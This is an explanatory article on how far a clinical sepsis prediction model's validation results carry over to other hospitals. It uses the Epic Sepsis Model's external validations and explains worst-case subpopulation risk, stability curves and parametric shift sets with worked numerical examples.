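# Using worst-case subpopulation risk to decide where a clinical prediction model is safe to deploy

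## Why can a validated clinical model fail in another hospital?

A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that turns a patient's data into a diagnosis or a risk estimate. It can be a point score that a nurse adds up at the bedside or a program in a hospital's electronic health record that updates every patient's result several times an hour. Developers build the model from past patients' records, then usually check it on evaluation data from patients with known outcomes whom they kept out of training. A good result is only weak evidence that the model will work well for patients elsewhere. Worst-case subpopulation risk uses the same evaluation data to estimate how large the model's error could become if the mix of patients, or the way clinicians work, changed by a stated amount. This might help a developer or hospital decide where the model is safe to use.

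Sepsis, the example used throughout, is a life-threatening reaction to severe infection. Early treatment is associated with better survival, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing, so many hospitals have bought systems to warn them of it.

### Scoring a model

Suppose a sepsis model gives five patients risks of 80%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the patients at 80% and 30% later develop sepsis.

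Loss measures the model's error on one patient. A common choice is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting sepsis as 1 and no sepsis as 0. The patient at 80%, who had sepsis, contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The patient at 30%, who also had sepsis despite the low prediction, contributes 0.49. The average loss over all five patients is 0.148. Statisticians call this average the risk. In medicine, a patient's risk is the chance of falling ill, but in "worst-case subpopulation risk" the word means average loss.

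AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The five patients make six such pairs. The model ranks five correctly and one incorrectly, because it gave a healthy patient a 40% risk and a septic patient a 30% risk. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

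AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. It would, however, change the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should develop it. If 40 do, the predicted risk is half the observed rate.

Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated once the hospital picks the score at which the model raises an alert. With a threshold of 35%, the model alerts on the patients at 80% and 40%. It detects one of the two sepsis cases (sensitivity 50%) and correctly raises no alert for two of the three patients without sepsis (specificity 67%). With a threshold of 15%, it detects both cases but also raises false alerts for two of the three other patients. Clinicians tend to care most about the positive predictive value, the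 share of alerts that are correct, which depends heavily on how common the disease is. Among 1,000 patients, a model with 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity produces 50 true alerts and 90 false ones if 100 patients have sepsis, but 10 true alerts and 98 false ones if only 20 do.

### What can change between hospitals

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, sort its causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Asking which part of the data has changed helps more when deciding where to deploy a model.

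The patient mix can move. Imagine a sepsis model whose average loss is 0.05 for patients who arrive with an infection and 0.20 for patients who develop one on the ward. In a hospital where 80% of patients belong to the group that arrives infected, the overall average is 0.08. In a referral hospital where that group makes up 30%, it is 0.155. The model hasn't changed, and neither has the disease. A real change of mix came with COVID-19. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from one widely used sepsis model around each health system's first COVID-19 case. Between three weeks before and three weeks after, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Cancelled elective surgery had left the hospitals with sicker patients. (The study did not measure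 accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right. There were still 43% more of them for staff to deal with.)

A validated model can fail in another hospital because clinical practice differs, even if the patients are the same. In one hospital, doctors order a lactate measurement only when they are already worried, so the order itself gives the model information about their suspicion. In another, nurses draw it from everyone on arrival, so the order adds no information. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that a model that relies on the test could become unsafe in a third hospital, where hardly anyone gets it. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, cite work by Agniel and colleagues in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing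 of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did.

The relation between a patient's data and the disease can also change, so that the same temperature and blood count go with a different chance of sepsis. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because, as Finlayson and colleagues explain, the pandemic had changed what a fever implied about bacterial sepsis. Evidently one event can change both the patient mix and this relation, and someone who sees a jump in alerts can't easily tell which is responsible. Changes in medical coding can also alter the relation. After the US Medicare and Medicaid agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to research cited in the supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' paper. For models that define sepsis by billing codes,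 this changed the outcome they were predicting.

These failures can also happen within a single hospital over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms in the later period.

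The standard statistical checks miss these differences between hospitals. Cross-validation splits the data into, say, ten random parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. The bootstrap draws patients from the same data with replacement to estimate how much a result varies by chance. Every test set from either method reflects the original hospital's patients, its habits in ordering tests, and its link between fever and sepsis. Adding more patients shrinks the error bar, but the estimate still describes performance at that hospital. A developer with data from several hospitals can hold out one at a time, which is better but only samples the differences among those hospitals.

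Hence external validation: testing the finished model on patients from a place or time other than those it was built on.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to a large share of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model as part of that software. The model is a penalized logistic regression, roughly a weighted sum of patient data with a penalty on large weights, and it produces a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The encounters came from three health care organisations, which did not include Michigan. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

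*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and the model calculated a score every 15 minutes. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnostic code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction close in time. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%.

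The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), and its calibration was poor. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. These counts give a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%, so clinicians would evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians had already recognized most of the cases the model found. Wong and colleagues counted only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom the model flagged and clinicians had not given timely antibiotics.

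The researchers used an alert threshold of 6, which Epic objected was too low, but it was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself suggested. AUROC also does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would still have missed at least the two-thirds of cases it missed at 6.

The definition of sepsis changed along with the hospital, so the fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 can't be attributed to the move alone. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. He did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

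*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much timing affects the measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge counted, 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, with only the scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Part of that last drop comes from a shortage of data early in a stay, since a comparison model that used no clinician orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, and Kamran and colleagues suspect that it had been picking up clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis from their orders. If they are right, the model was vulnerable to shifts in clinical practice from the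 start, because its accuracy would depend on when local doctors order blood tests.

### What happened to the model

The original version of the Epic sepsis model also did badly in two county emergency departments in Texas, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

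Epic had already released a second version in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it), and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, using the same definition of sepsis. The new version performed better at every site, but its performance varied considerably between sites, even though each had first tuned it locally.

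| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are right at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a blood count in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

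The row of scores is probably the most practical warning. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have missed more than the 40% of cases it misses at its own threshold of 14.

The last two rows reflect a difference in patients and a difference in practice. Wong and colleagues think the model handles infections that patients bring in with them better than those that begin in hospital, and the two sites with the most emergency department cases have the two highest AUROCs. Lyons and colleagues had already linked a sepsis model's uneven performance to such differences among nine networked hospitals. Epic advises against using the new model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they draw blood and get a result. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour, with no usable score. Four sites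 are too few to separate these explanations. The 2026 accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because the alerts were live and could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis.

The same study shows that a narrow bootstrap interval at one hospital does not indicate how well a model will perform at another. When performance was measured the same way at every site, the original version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 at the worst site (bootstrap interval 0.64–0.65) to 0.84 at the best (0.83–0.85).

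Testing the model at each candidate hospital would show whether it works there, and Wong and colleagues recommend such local validation. But developers still have to decide where to try the model first, and collecting many independent datasets is often too expensive. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that even a developer who has many datasets can conclude little if the hospitals are too similar or if their differences are unknown. Analyzing existing data also can't show how a model will perform under conditions the data don't cover. For example, emergency department records can't show how it performs in intensive care, where things happen to patients that never happen in an emergency department. For less extreme differences, the evaluation data already include patients whose outcomes are easy or hard to predict, and patients whom clinicians tested early, late or never. The question is how much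 patients and practice elsewhere can differ from those in data from one or a few hospitals before the model's error becomes unacceptable.

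## What is worst-case subpopulation risk?

Worst-case subpopulation risk is a model's highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a stated share of the evaluation data. An adversary who wanted to make the model look bad could choose which evaluation patients to count. Suppose they can leave out whole kinds of patient, such as everyone under 60, but must keep at least a fifth of the total. They may know how often the model errs for each kind of patient, but they can't select individuals based on whether the model got them wrong. The highest average loss they can produce is the worst-case risk at a subpopulation share (α) of 20%.

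In an invented example, a sepsis model has a loss of 1 for each patient it gets wrong (a false alert or a missed case) and 0 for each patient it gets right, so its average loss in a group is the group's error rate. The evaluation data contain five kinds of patient.

| Group | Share of patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% |
| B | 30% | 4% |
| C | 15% | 8% |
| D | 10% | 15% |
| E | 5% | 30% |

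The average error over everyone is 6.2%. If the adversary has to keep only 5% of the patients, they keep group E, and the error is 30%. At 10%, group E isn't large enough, so they add half of group D and the error falls to 22.5%. At 20% they keep E, D and a third of C, which gives (5 × 30 + 10 × 15 + 5 × 8) / 20 = 17%. At 30% they keep all of C, D and E, for an error of 14%. (The third of C is a random third, so its error rate is still 8%.)

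### The definition in symbols

The adversary chooses by the shifting variables (W), the characteristics whose distribution may change. In the example W is just the group letter. For a real sepsis model it might be age, sex, ward and kidney function. The conditional risk (μ) is the average loss among patients who share the same values of W:

μ(W) = E[loss | W]

Let P be the distribution of W in the evaluation data. A subpopulation Q has share a if P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, which means that mixing Q with some remainder Q′ in those proportions gives back the evaluation population. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define the worst-case risk as

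R(α) = sup { E_Q[μ(W)] : Q has a share of at least α }

Here E_Q is the average over Q, and sup, the supremum, is in practice the maximum. Subbaswamy and colleagues, working at about the same time, describe the adversary's choice with a function h, which gives the fraction of each kind of patient to keep. At α = 20% in the example, h is 1 for D and E, 1/3 for C and 0 for A and B. Their version can also hold some characteristics fixed, which allows for changes in practice among the same patients. Li and colleagues write Z for the shifting variables, and Subbaswamy and colleagues write 1 − α for the share called α here.

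Averaging the loss within each kind of patient first stops the adversary from picking out the model's individual mistakes. Without that step, the worst-case error would be 100% at α = 5%, and 6.2/20 = 31% instead of 17% at α = 20%. A hospital might admit more old people, or more people with kidney failure, and the model will err on some of them, but the hospital doesn't admit patients because the model will misjudge them. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) train models against the same worst case in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, and they consider the calculation on individual losses too conservative for this reason. A high loss for one patient may be random noise. The two calculations generally agree only if W determines each patient's loss exactly.

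### The average of the worst tail

The adversary selects kinds of patient in descending order of μ until they make up a fraction α of the population. R(α) is therefore the average of μ over the selected patients.

In finance, the same calculation is called conditional value-at-risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use it to measure a portfolio's average loss in its worst outcomes, commonly the worst 10%, 5% or 1%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, define expected shortfall as the "average loss in the worst 100α% cases" and prove that it equals conditional value-at-risk. For a clinical model, the cases are kinds of patient, each with its own average loss, rather than possible futures for one portfolio.

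The financial work also supplies a formula, known as the dual, which replaces the search over all subpopulations with a search for a single number, η:

R(α) = inf over η of { η + E[(μ(W) − η)₊] / α }

The infimum (inf) is in practice the minimum, and (x)₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. E is the average over the whole evaluation population.

With α = 20% and η = 4%, the error rate exceeds η by 4 points in group C, 11 in D and 26 in E, which averages 3 points over all patients. Dividing by 0.2 and adding η gives 15 + 4 = 19%. The result is 18.75% with η = 15% and 17% with η = 8%, which is the lowest result any η gives. The best η is the error rate at which the adversary, choosing patients from the highest error rate down, reaches 20% of all patients. Here that is group C's error rate, 8%. This cut-off is called the (1 − α)-quantile of μ.

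The formula works because every η gives an upper bound on what the adversary can achieve:

E_Q[μ] ≤ η + E_Q[(μ − η)₊] ≤ η + E[(μ − η)₊] / α

The left-hand inequality holds because replacing negative differences with zero can only raise an average. The right-hand inequality holds because no kind of patient can be more than 1/α times as common in Q as in the evaluation data. The adversary can reach the lowest of these upper bounds by keeping all the patients above the cut-off and as many of those on it as they need.

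The cut-off is itself a popular measure, called value-at-risk in finance. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that value-at-risk does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. This weakness would matter in a hospital. If the sepsis model got 90% of group E wrong instead of 30%, the cut-off at α = 20% would stay at 8%, while the worst-case risk would rise from 17% to 32%.

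Sarykalin and colleagues point out that when losses come in lumps, calculating conditional value-at-risk can require counting part of a lump. It is therefore not simply the average of everything beyond the cut-off, which is a common misreading. In their example, there are six equally likely scenarios and the tail is 5/12, so it includes the two worst scenarios and half of the third-worst. Splitting group C into thirds is the same step. Without it, the adversary would have to take all of C as soon as α passed 15%, and the worst-case error would drop at once from 20% to 14%. Splitting makes little difference when W includes a finely graded variable such as age in years, but it can make a large difference when there are only a few groups.

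### The stability curve and the robustness threshold

Plotting the worst-case risk against α gives the stability curve. For the sepsis model it runs through these points:

| Share α | Worst-case subpopulation | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | E | 30% |
| 10% | E, half of D | 22.5% |
| 15% | E, D | 20% |
| 20% | E, D, a third of C | 17% |
| 30% | E, D, C | 14% |
| 50% | E, D, C, two thirds of B | 10% |
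| 60% | E, D, C, B | 9% |
| 100% | Everyone | 6.2% |

Below 5% the curve is flat at 30%, because no kind of patient has a higher error rate than group E. Acerbi and Tasche prove that a tail average has no jumps and never rises as the share grows, so every stability curve starts at its highest point and descends to the ordinary average. If a model erred equally often for every kind of patient, its curve would be a horizontal line.

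Someone still has to decide which α to look at. Li and colleagues suggest starting from a group that people already care about. They work with data on 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can differ tenfold from one patient to the next. If a dosing model should work for patients of every race aged 50 or over, α can be the share of the smallest such group, which is 5% of the data. The estimate then also covers every other group of that size or larger that W can define, including ones nobody has thought of. (At 5%, the loss was as much as six times the average.)

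The other way round is to begin with the tolerance, the highest average loss that the people responsible will accept, and look for the share at which the curve reaches it. Li and colleagues define the robustness threshold as

α* = inf { α : R(α) ≤ tolerance }

With a tolerance of 14%, the sepsis model has an α* of 30%. α* falls to 15% if the tolerance is 20% and rises to 50% if it is 10%. A smaller α* is better because the model stays within the tolerance even in smaller subpopulations. With a tolerance of 5%, no share works, because the model exceeds 5% on average. Li and colleagues call α* a "certificate of robustness", which guarantees acceptable performance in every subpopulation larger than α*.

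### From subpopulations to other hospitals

A statement about subpopulations of the evaluation data can apply to another hospital because that hospital's mix of patients may match the mix in one of those subpopulations. A population has the same mix as some subpopulation of share α or larger if and only if no kind of patient is more than 1/α times as common in it as in the evaluation data. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) state this rule for distributions in general in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

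If Q makes up a fraction α of the evaluation population, a kind of patient that forms 50% of Q must form at least 50% × α of the whole, so it is at most 1/α times as common in Q as in the whole. Conversely, if no kind of patient exceeds that limit, we can draw a fraction α of the evaluation population in Q's proportions without running out of any kind.

At α = 20%, the limit on each group's growth is five times its current share. Group E could grow from 5% of patients to 25%, group D from 10% to 50% and group C from 15% to 75%. In the worst hospital within this limit, E and D are at their maximum and C makes up the remaining quarter. The model's error there is 0.25 × 30 + 0.50 × 15 + 0.25 × 8 = 17%, as before.

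Now suppose groups A to E make up 20, 20, 25, 25 and 10% of a hospital's patients. Group D has the largest relative increase. It is 2.5 times as common as in the evaluation data, so the relevant share is 1/2.5 = 40% and the worst-case error is 11.5%. Reweighting the five error rates to match this exact mix gives an error of just under 10%. A hospital that knows its mix can do this instead of using the worst case. The worst case is useful when a hospital knows only roughly how its patients differ from the evaluation data, or expects them to change.

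The rule limits only increases, so a kind of patient can become rarer or disappear without affecting α. No choice of α covers a kind of patient who never appears in the evaluation data, because any multiple of zero is zero. Specialist hospitals can require a small α. One that treated only group E would have 20 times the original share of those patients, so α would have to be 5% or lower. The limit also applies to combinations of characteristics, whose increases can multiply. If age and dialysis are unrelated in both hospitals, doubling both the share of patients over 80 and the share on dialysis makes dialysis patients over 80 four times as common.

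All of this assumes that the error within each kind of patient stays the same. When W contains only some of the patient's characteristics, everything else that affects the error has to keep the same distribution among patients with the same W. Duchi and colleagues warn that this may be too optimistic if something unmeasured affects the outcome and varies between groups. Their example is predicting re-offending from the type of crime without knowing people's income or where they live. In the sepsis example, suppose another hospital has the same mix of patients but orders blood tests differently, and the error in group C doubles to 16%. The average error rises from 6.2% to 7.4%. The bound at α = 100% is then too low, because it stays at 6.2% when the mix of patients doesn't change.

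### Why a list of groups can miss the problem

The usual way to look for groups on which a model performs poorly is to test a list of named groups, such as women, men, patients under 65 and patients over 65. Suppose a model errs on 2% of younger women and older men, and on 10% of older women and younger men, with equal numbers in each of the four groups. The error is then 6% for women, men, younger patients and older patients alike, so the model passes every test at a tolerance of 7%. With age and sex together as the shifting variables, however, the worst-case error at α = 50% is 10%.

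Li and colleagues took the warfarin dosing model with the best average accuracy and plotted its squared error in predicting the square root of the dose. They grouped patients by age, by race, and by age and race together. The combined plot showed significant variation between groups that did not appear in the separate plots.

A longer list can include combinations of characteristics, but ten yes-or-no characteristics already make 1,024 combinations. Many of these will have only a handful of patients, and some will look bad by chance. Worst-case risk doesn't need a list, but it does need an estimate of μ for every combination, which is hard to get when patients are few.

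Adding variables to W can raise the worst-case risk but never lower it. Suppose half the patients in group D, which has a 15% error, have a 5% error and the other half have a 25% error. If a variable added to W separates the two halves, the adversary will take the harder half, and the worst-case error at α = 10% will rise from 22.5% to 27.5%, even though the model and patients are the same. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless W is stated, and two models' figures are comparable only if both use the same W.

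Named groups are still worth testing. A hospital may have a duty towards a particular group that makes up 3% of its patients, and a worst-case figure at α = 20% won't show the model's error for that group.

### How the threshold can mislead

A model with an α* of 30% can still exceed the error tolerance for some groups of patients. In the sepsis example, the model is wrong 30% of the time for Group E, more than twice the tolerance. The guarantee doesn't apply to Group E because it is only 5% of the data. Group D's error of 15% is also over the tolerance. However, α* doesn't separate good groups from bad ones by size, since Group C is only 15% of patients and its 8% error is well within the tolerance.

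Even in a subpopulation large enough for the guarantee to apply, only the average error rate has to be acceptable. Groups C, D and E together make up 30% of the data and average exactly 14%, but the error rate in group E is much higher. The threshold α* also doesn't show how high the error rate gets in smaller subpopulations. A second model with error rates of 12%, 15% and 18% in C, D and E, and the same rates as before in A and B, would also have an α* of 30%. Its error rate in the worst group is far lower, but only the full stability curve shows this difference.

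The guarantee also covers only groups defined by W. If W is age and sex, a model's average error could exceed the tolerance for the 40% of patients who arrive by ambulance without changing α*, as long as its average error for each combination of age and sex stayed the same.

The shares refer to the evaluation data, and forgetting this is the mistake most likely to cause harm at a new hospital. Group E is small in that data, so a developer might dismiss it as a minor exception. With an α* of 30%, the guarantee covers a group growing to at most 3.3 times its share in the evaluation data, which for group E is about 17% of patients. If group E made up 40% of patients at a referral hospital and the other groups kept their relative proportions, the model's average error would be 15%, above the tolerance of 14%.

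## Which changes in patients and practice can the estimate cover?

The estimate covers only the changes its user allows for when choosing the variables. With groups A to E, the adversary could change the mix of every characteristic in W. This is appropriate for a hospital with different patients, but not for one where the patients are much the same and doctors order more blood tests. The version of worst-case risk that Subbaswamy and colleagues developed handles both cases because the user can hold some characteristics fixed.

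### Fixed and shifting variables

The user sorts everything recorded about a patient, including the outcome, into three sets. The fixed variables (Z) keep the distribution they have in the evaluation data. The shifting variables (W) may change their distribution among patients with the same Z. The remaining variables (V) depend on the other two. The distribution of the data then splits into three factors:

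P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) × P(W | Z) × P(Z)

The adversary may replace only the middle factor, P(W | Z). Suppose Z is age and W is whether a doctor ordered a lactate test. P(W | Z) is then how often doctors order the test at each age. The hospital's age mix, P(Z), stays fixed. So does P(V | W, Z), which describes everything else about patients of a given age and test status, such as their vital signs and whether they have sepsis.

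The adversary still chooses a fraction h of each kind of patient to keep, but now has to keep the same share α at every value of Z:

R(α) = sup over h of E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)] / α, where E[h(W, Z) | Z] = α

A subset with 40% of all patients must therefore contain 40% of the 30-year-olds and 40% of the 80-year-olds. In the tail-average formula, the single cut-off η becomes a separate cut-off for each value of Z.

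An invented set of 1,000 patients shows the difference this makes. The model's average error over all of them is 7.2%.

| Age | Lactate test | Patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | No | 450 | 2% |
| Under 65 | Yes | 50 | 10% |
| 65 or over | No | 350 | 8% |
| 65 or over | Yes | 150 | 20% |

At α = 40%, the adversary keeps 400 patients. If age and testing can both shift, it takes all 200 tested patients and 200 untested patients aged 65 or over. The error is 12.75%, and the share of patients aged 65 or over rises from 50% to 87.5%. If only testing can shift, the adversary must take 200 patients from each age group to keep the age mix unchanged. It again takes every tested patient, but 150 of the untested patients must now be under 65, and the error is 10.5%. Both subsets have a testing rate of 50%, up from 20%, so the extra 2.25 points in the first subset come entirely from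 its older age mix.

Age has to be in Z to keep the age mix constant. Without it, an adversary who sees only test status would take the 200 tested patients and a random 200 of the untested ones. Since doctors test older patients more often, 59% of that subset would be 65 or over. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same effect with a real diagnostic model at a share of 60%. When they let all the features shift, the ages in the worst-case subset differed substantially from those in the data, but when they let only test ordering shift, the ages stayed the same.

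The choice of variables depends on the question.

| Question | Shifting variables (W) | Fixed variables (Z) | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if the patients are different? | Demographics and medical history | None | Practice and disease among patients with the same demographics and history |
| What if doctors order a test more or less often? | Test order (yes or no) | The patient information that doctors use to decide | Everything else among patients with the same information and test status |
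| What if sepsis is more or less common? | Sepsis (yes or no) | None | The characteristics of patients with sepsis, and of patients without it |

### When a shift can be read as a change of policy

The worst-case subset may contain more test orders, but its error rate doesn't necessarily show what would happen if a hospital ordered more tests. Suppose a fifth of patients look very ill, and a model errs on 20% of them and 5% of the others, whether or not they have a lactate test. Doctors test 80% of those who look very ill and 10% of the rest, so two thirds of tested patients look very ill. The model errs on 15% of tested patients, compared with 8% of patients overall.

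If this hospital began to test everyone, the error would stay at 8%, because its patients would be the same people as before. But the estimate for a hospital that tests everyone appears to be 15% when test ordering is the shifting variable and nothing is fixed, because the worst 24% of patients are then exactly the tested ones.

How ill a patient looks is a confounder here because it affects both whether the doctor orders the test and how likely the model is to err. With appearance in Z, the worst-case error is 8% at every α, which is correct. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a shift in P(W | Z) can represent a change of policy if there are no unrecorded confounders and Z contains all the variables that W doesn't affect. This still holds if Z includes extra variables, as long as they come before the test order. The lactate result can't go in Z because it exists only if someone ordered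 the test.

Records often omit what a doctor noticed at the bedside. A second proof by Subbaswamy and colleagues allows for some unrecorded confounders, but the user must know the causal diagram well enough to pick the right recorded variables for Z. In their sepsis experiment, they fixed demographics and disease status. Disease status probably captures only part of how ill a patient looked. If an important confounder is missing, the worst-case figure still describes a subset of the evaluation data, but it may be too high or too low for a hospital that changes its policy.

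### Why a plausible α is hard to choose

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) object in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that it is often unclear which α is plausible. Even a moderate value can produce a worst case that no hospital would resemble.

Suppose disease status is the fixed variable, and doctors order a lactate test for 25% of patients without sepsis and 60% of patients with it. A model that treats the order as a sign of sepsis will do worst on patients without sepsis who had the test and septic patients who didn't. An adversary who has to keep 20 of every 100 patients in each group can keep only tested patients without sepsis, since 25 had the test, and only untested septic patients, since 40 had no test. The result is a hospital where doctors order the test for every patient without sepsis and for no septic patient.

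| Share α | Healthy patients tested | Septic patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 60% |
| 80% | 31% | 50% |
| 65% | 38% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 63% | 0% |
| 25% or less | 100% | 0% |

When the share α is below 65%, doctors in the worst-case hospital test healthy patients more often than septic ones. But covering a realistic hospital can require a share that low. If doctors elsewhere test 50% of healthy patients and 80% of septic ones, tested healthy patients are twice as common there, so α must be 50% or less to cover that hospital. At 50%, though, the adversary can also cut testing of septic patients to 20%. The estimate is still a valid upper limit for the realistic hospital, but it is loose.

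I would expect the objection to matter less for overall error when the disease is rare.

If 2% of patients have sepsis, changing their tests can move the overall error rate by at most 2 percentage points. Most of the worst case then comes from testing all the healthy patients, and some hospitals do test everyone on arrival. The objection is stronger if the loss counts missed cases heavily, or if half the patients are sick, as in the example that Thams and colleagues use. It also matters more when a model fails than when it passes, because a model may exceed the tolerance only because of the impossible part of the worst case, whereas one that stays within the tolerance even in an impossible hospital has passed a harder test than it needed to.

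Users can guard against this by checking the worst-case subset's testing rates as well as its error. They can also choose α to match a known difference between hospitals, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did with two hospitals' testing rates.

Another approach, used for the robustness threshold α*, is to fix the acceptable loss first and then find the smallest shift that pushes the loss above it. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) defines a system's stability this way. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes such measures as more intuitive than those that need a shift size in advance. But someone still has to judge whether such a shift could happen, which is much the same question as whether α is plausible.

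### Limiting the change in testing directly

Thams and colleagues instead describe the change in practice with a few adjustable numbers and limit those. They start from the log-odds of a test. If doctors test 25% of healthy patients, the odds are 1 to 3 and the log-odds are log(1/3), or −1.10. For the 60% of septic patients who get the test, the log-odds are 0.41. A shift adds a number δ to the log-odds:

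new probability of a test = σ(η + δ)

Here η is the original log-odds (not the cut-off η in the tail-average formula), and σ converts log-odds to a probability. With δ = 1 for everyone, testing rises from 25% to 48% among healthy patients and from 60% to 80% among septic ones. With δ = −1, it falls to 11% and 36%. Doctors still test septic patients more often in both cases. The user can also give healthy and septic patients different values of δ, or let δ vary with age, and then set limits on each value.

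Reweighting the evaluation data then gives an estimate of the loss for a given δ. Each patient's weight is the new probability of what happened to them divided by the old probability. For δ = 1, a healthy patient who had the test gets a weight of 48/25, or about 1.9, and a healthy patient who didn't gets 52/75, or about 0.7. If the model errs on 40% of tested healthy patients and 10% of untested ones, its error among healthy patients rises from 17.5% to 24.3%.

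Finding the worst δ this way is difficult. With several values of δ, the search can get stuck at a shift that is only locally the worst, and a few patients with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss with a quadratic curve around the original data:

E_δ[loss] ≈ E[loss] + δᵀ SG¹ + ½ δᵀ SG² δ

SG¹ is the slope of the loss at δ = 0 and SG² is its curvature. We can estimate both from the original data without weights. For a single δ, the slope is the average covariance between the loss and test ordering among patients with the same Z. It is positive if the model errs more often on tested patients than on similar untested ones. For the healthy patients above, the slope is 5.6 percentage points and the curvature 2.8, so the approximation at δ = 1 is 17.5 + 5.6 + 1.4 = 24.5%, close to the exact 24.3%. The approximation is useful only for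 fairly small shifts. At δ = 3 it gives 47%, but the exact figure is 36%, and the error can't exceed the 40% seen in tested patients.

Thams and colleagues compared the two methods on computer-generated faces, with 31 adjustable numbers and a model that predicted gender. The quadratic method found a more damaging shift in 96 of 100 simulations and took 0.01 seconds on average, against 2.14 for the reweighting search. The reweighting search also underestimated accuracy under the shifts it selected (82.1% on average, against a true 88.9%), probably because it selected shifts where the estimate was noisy. But for a simple yes-or-no variable, such as whether one test was ordered, reweighting gave estimates close to the true values even for large shifts.

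### The laboratory-testing example

Thams and colleagues also simulated a hospital in which half the patients are sick. Doctors test 27% of the healthy patients and 73% of the sick ones, and the model is right 75% of the time. For any subpopulation share below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

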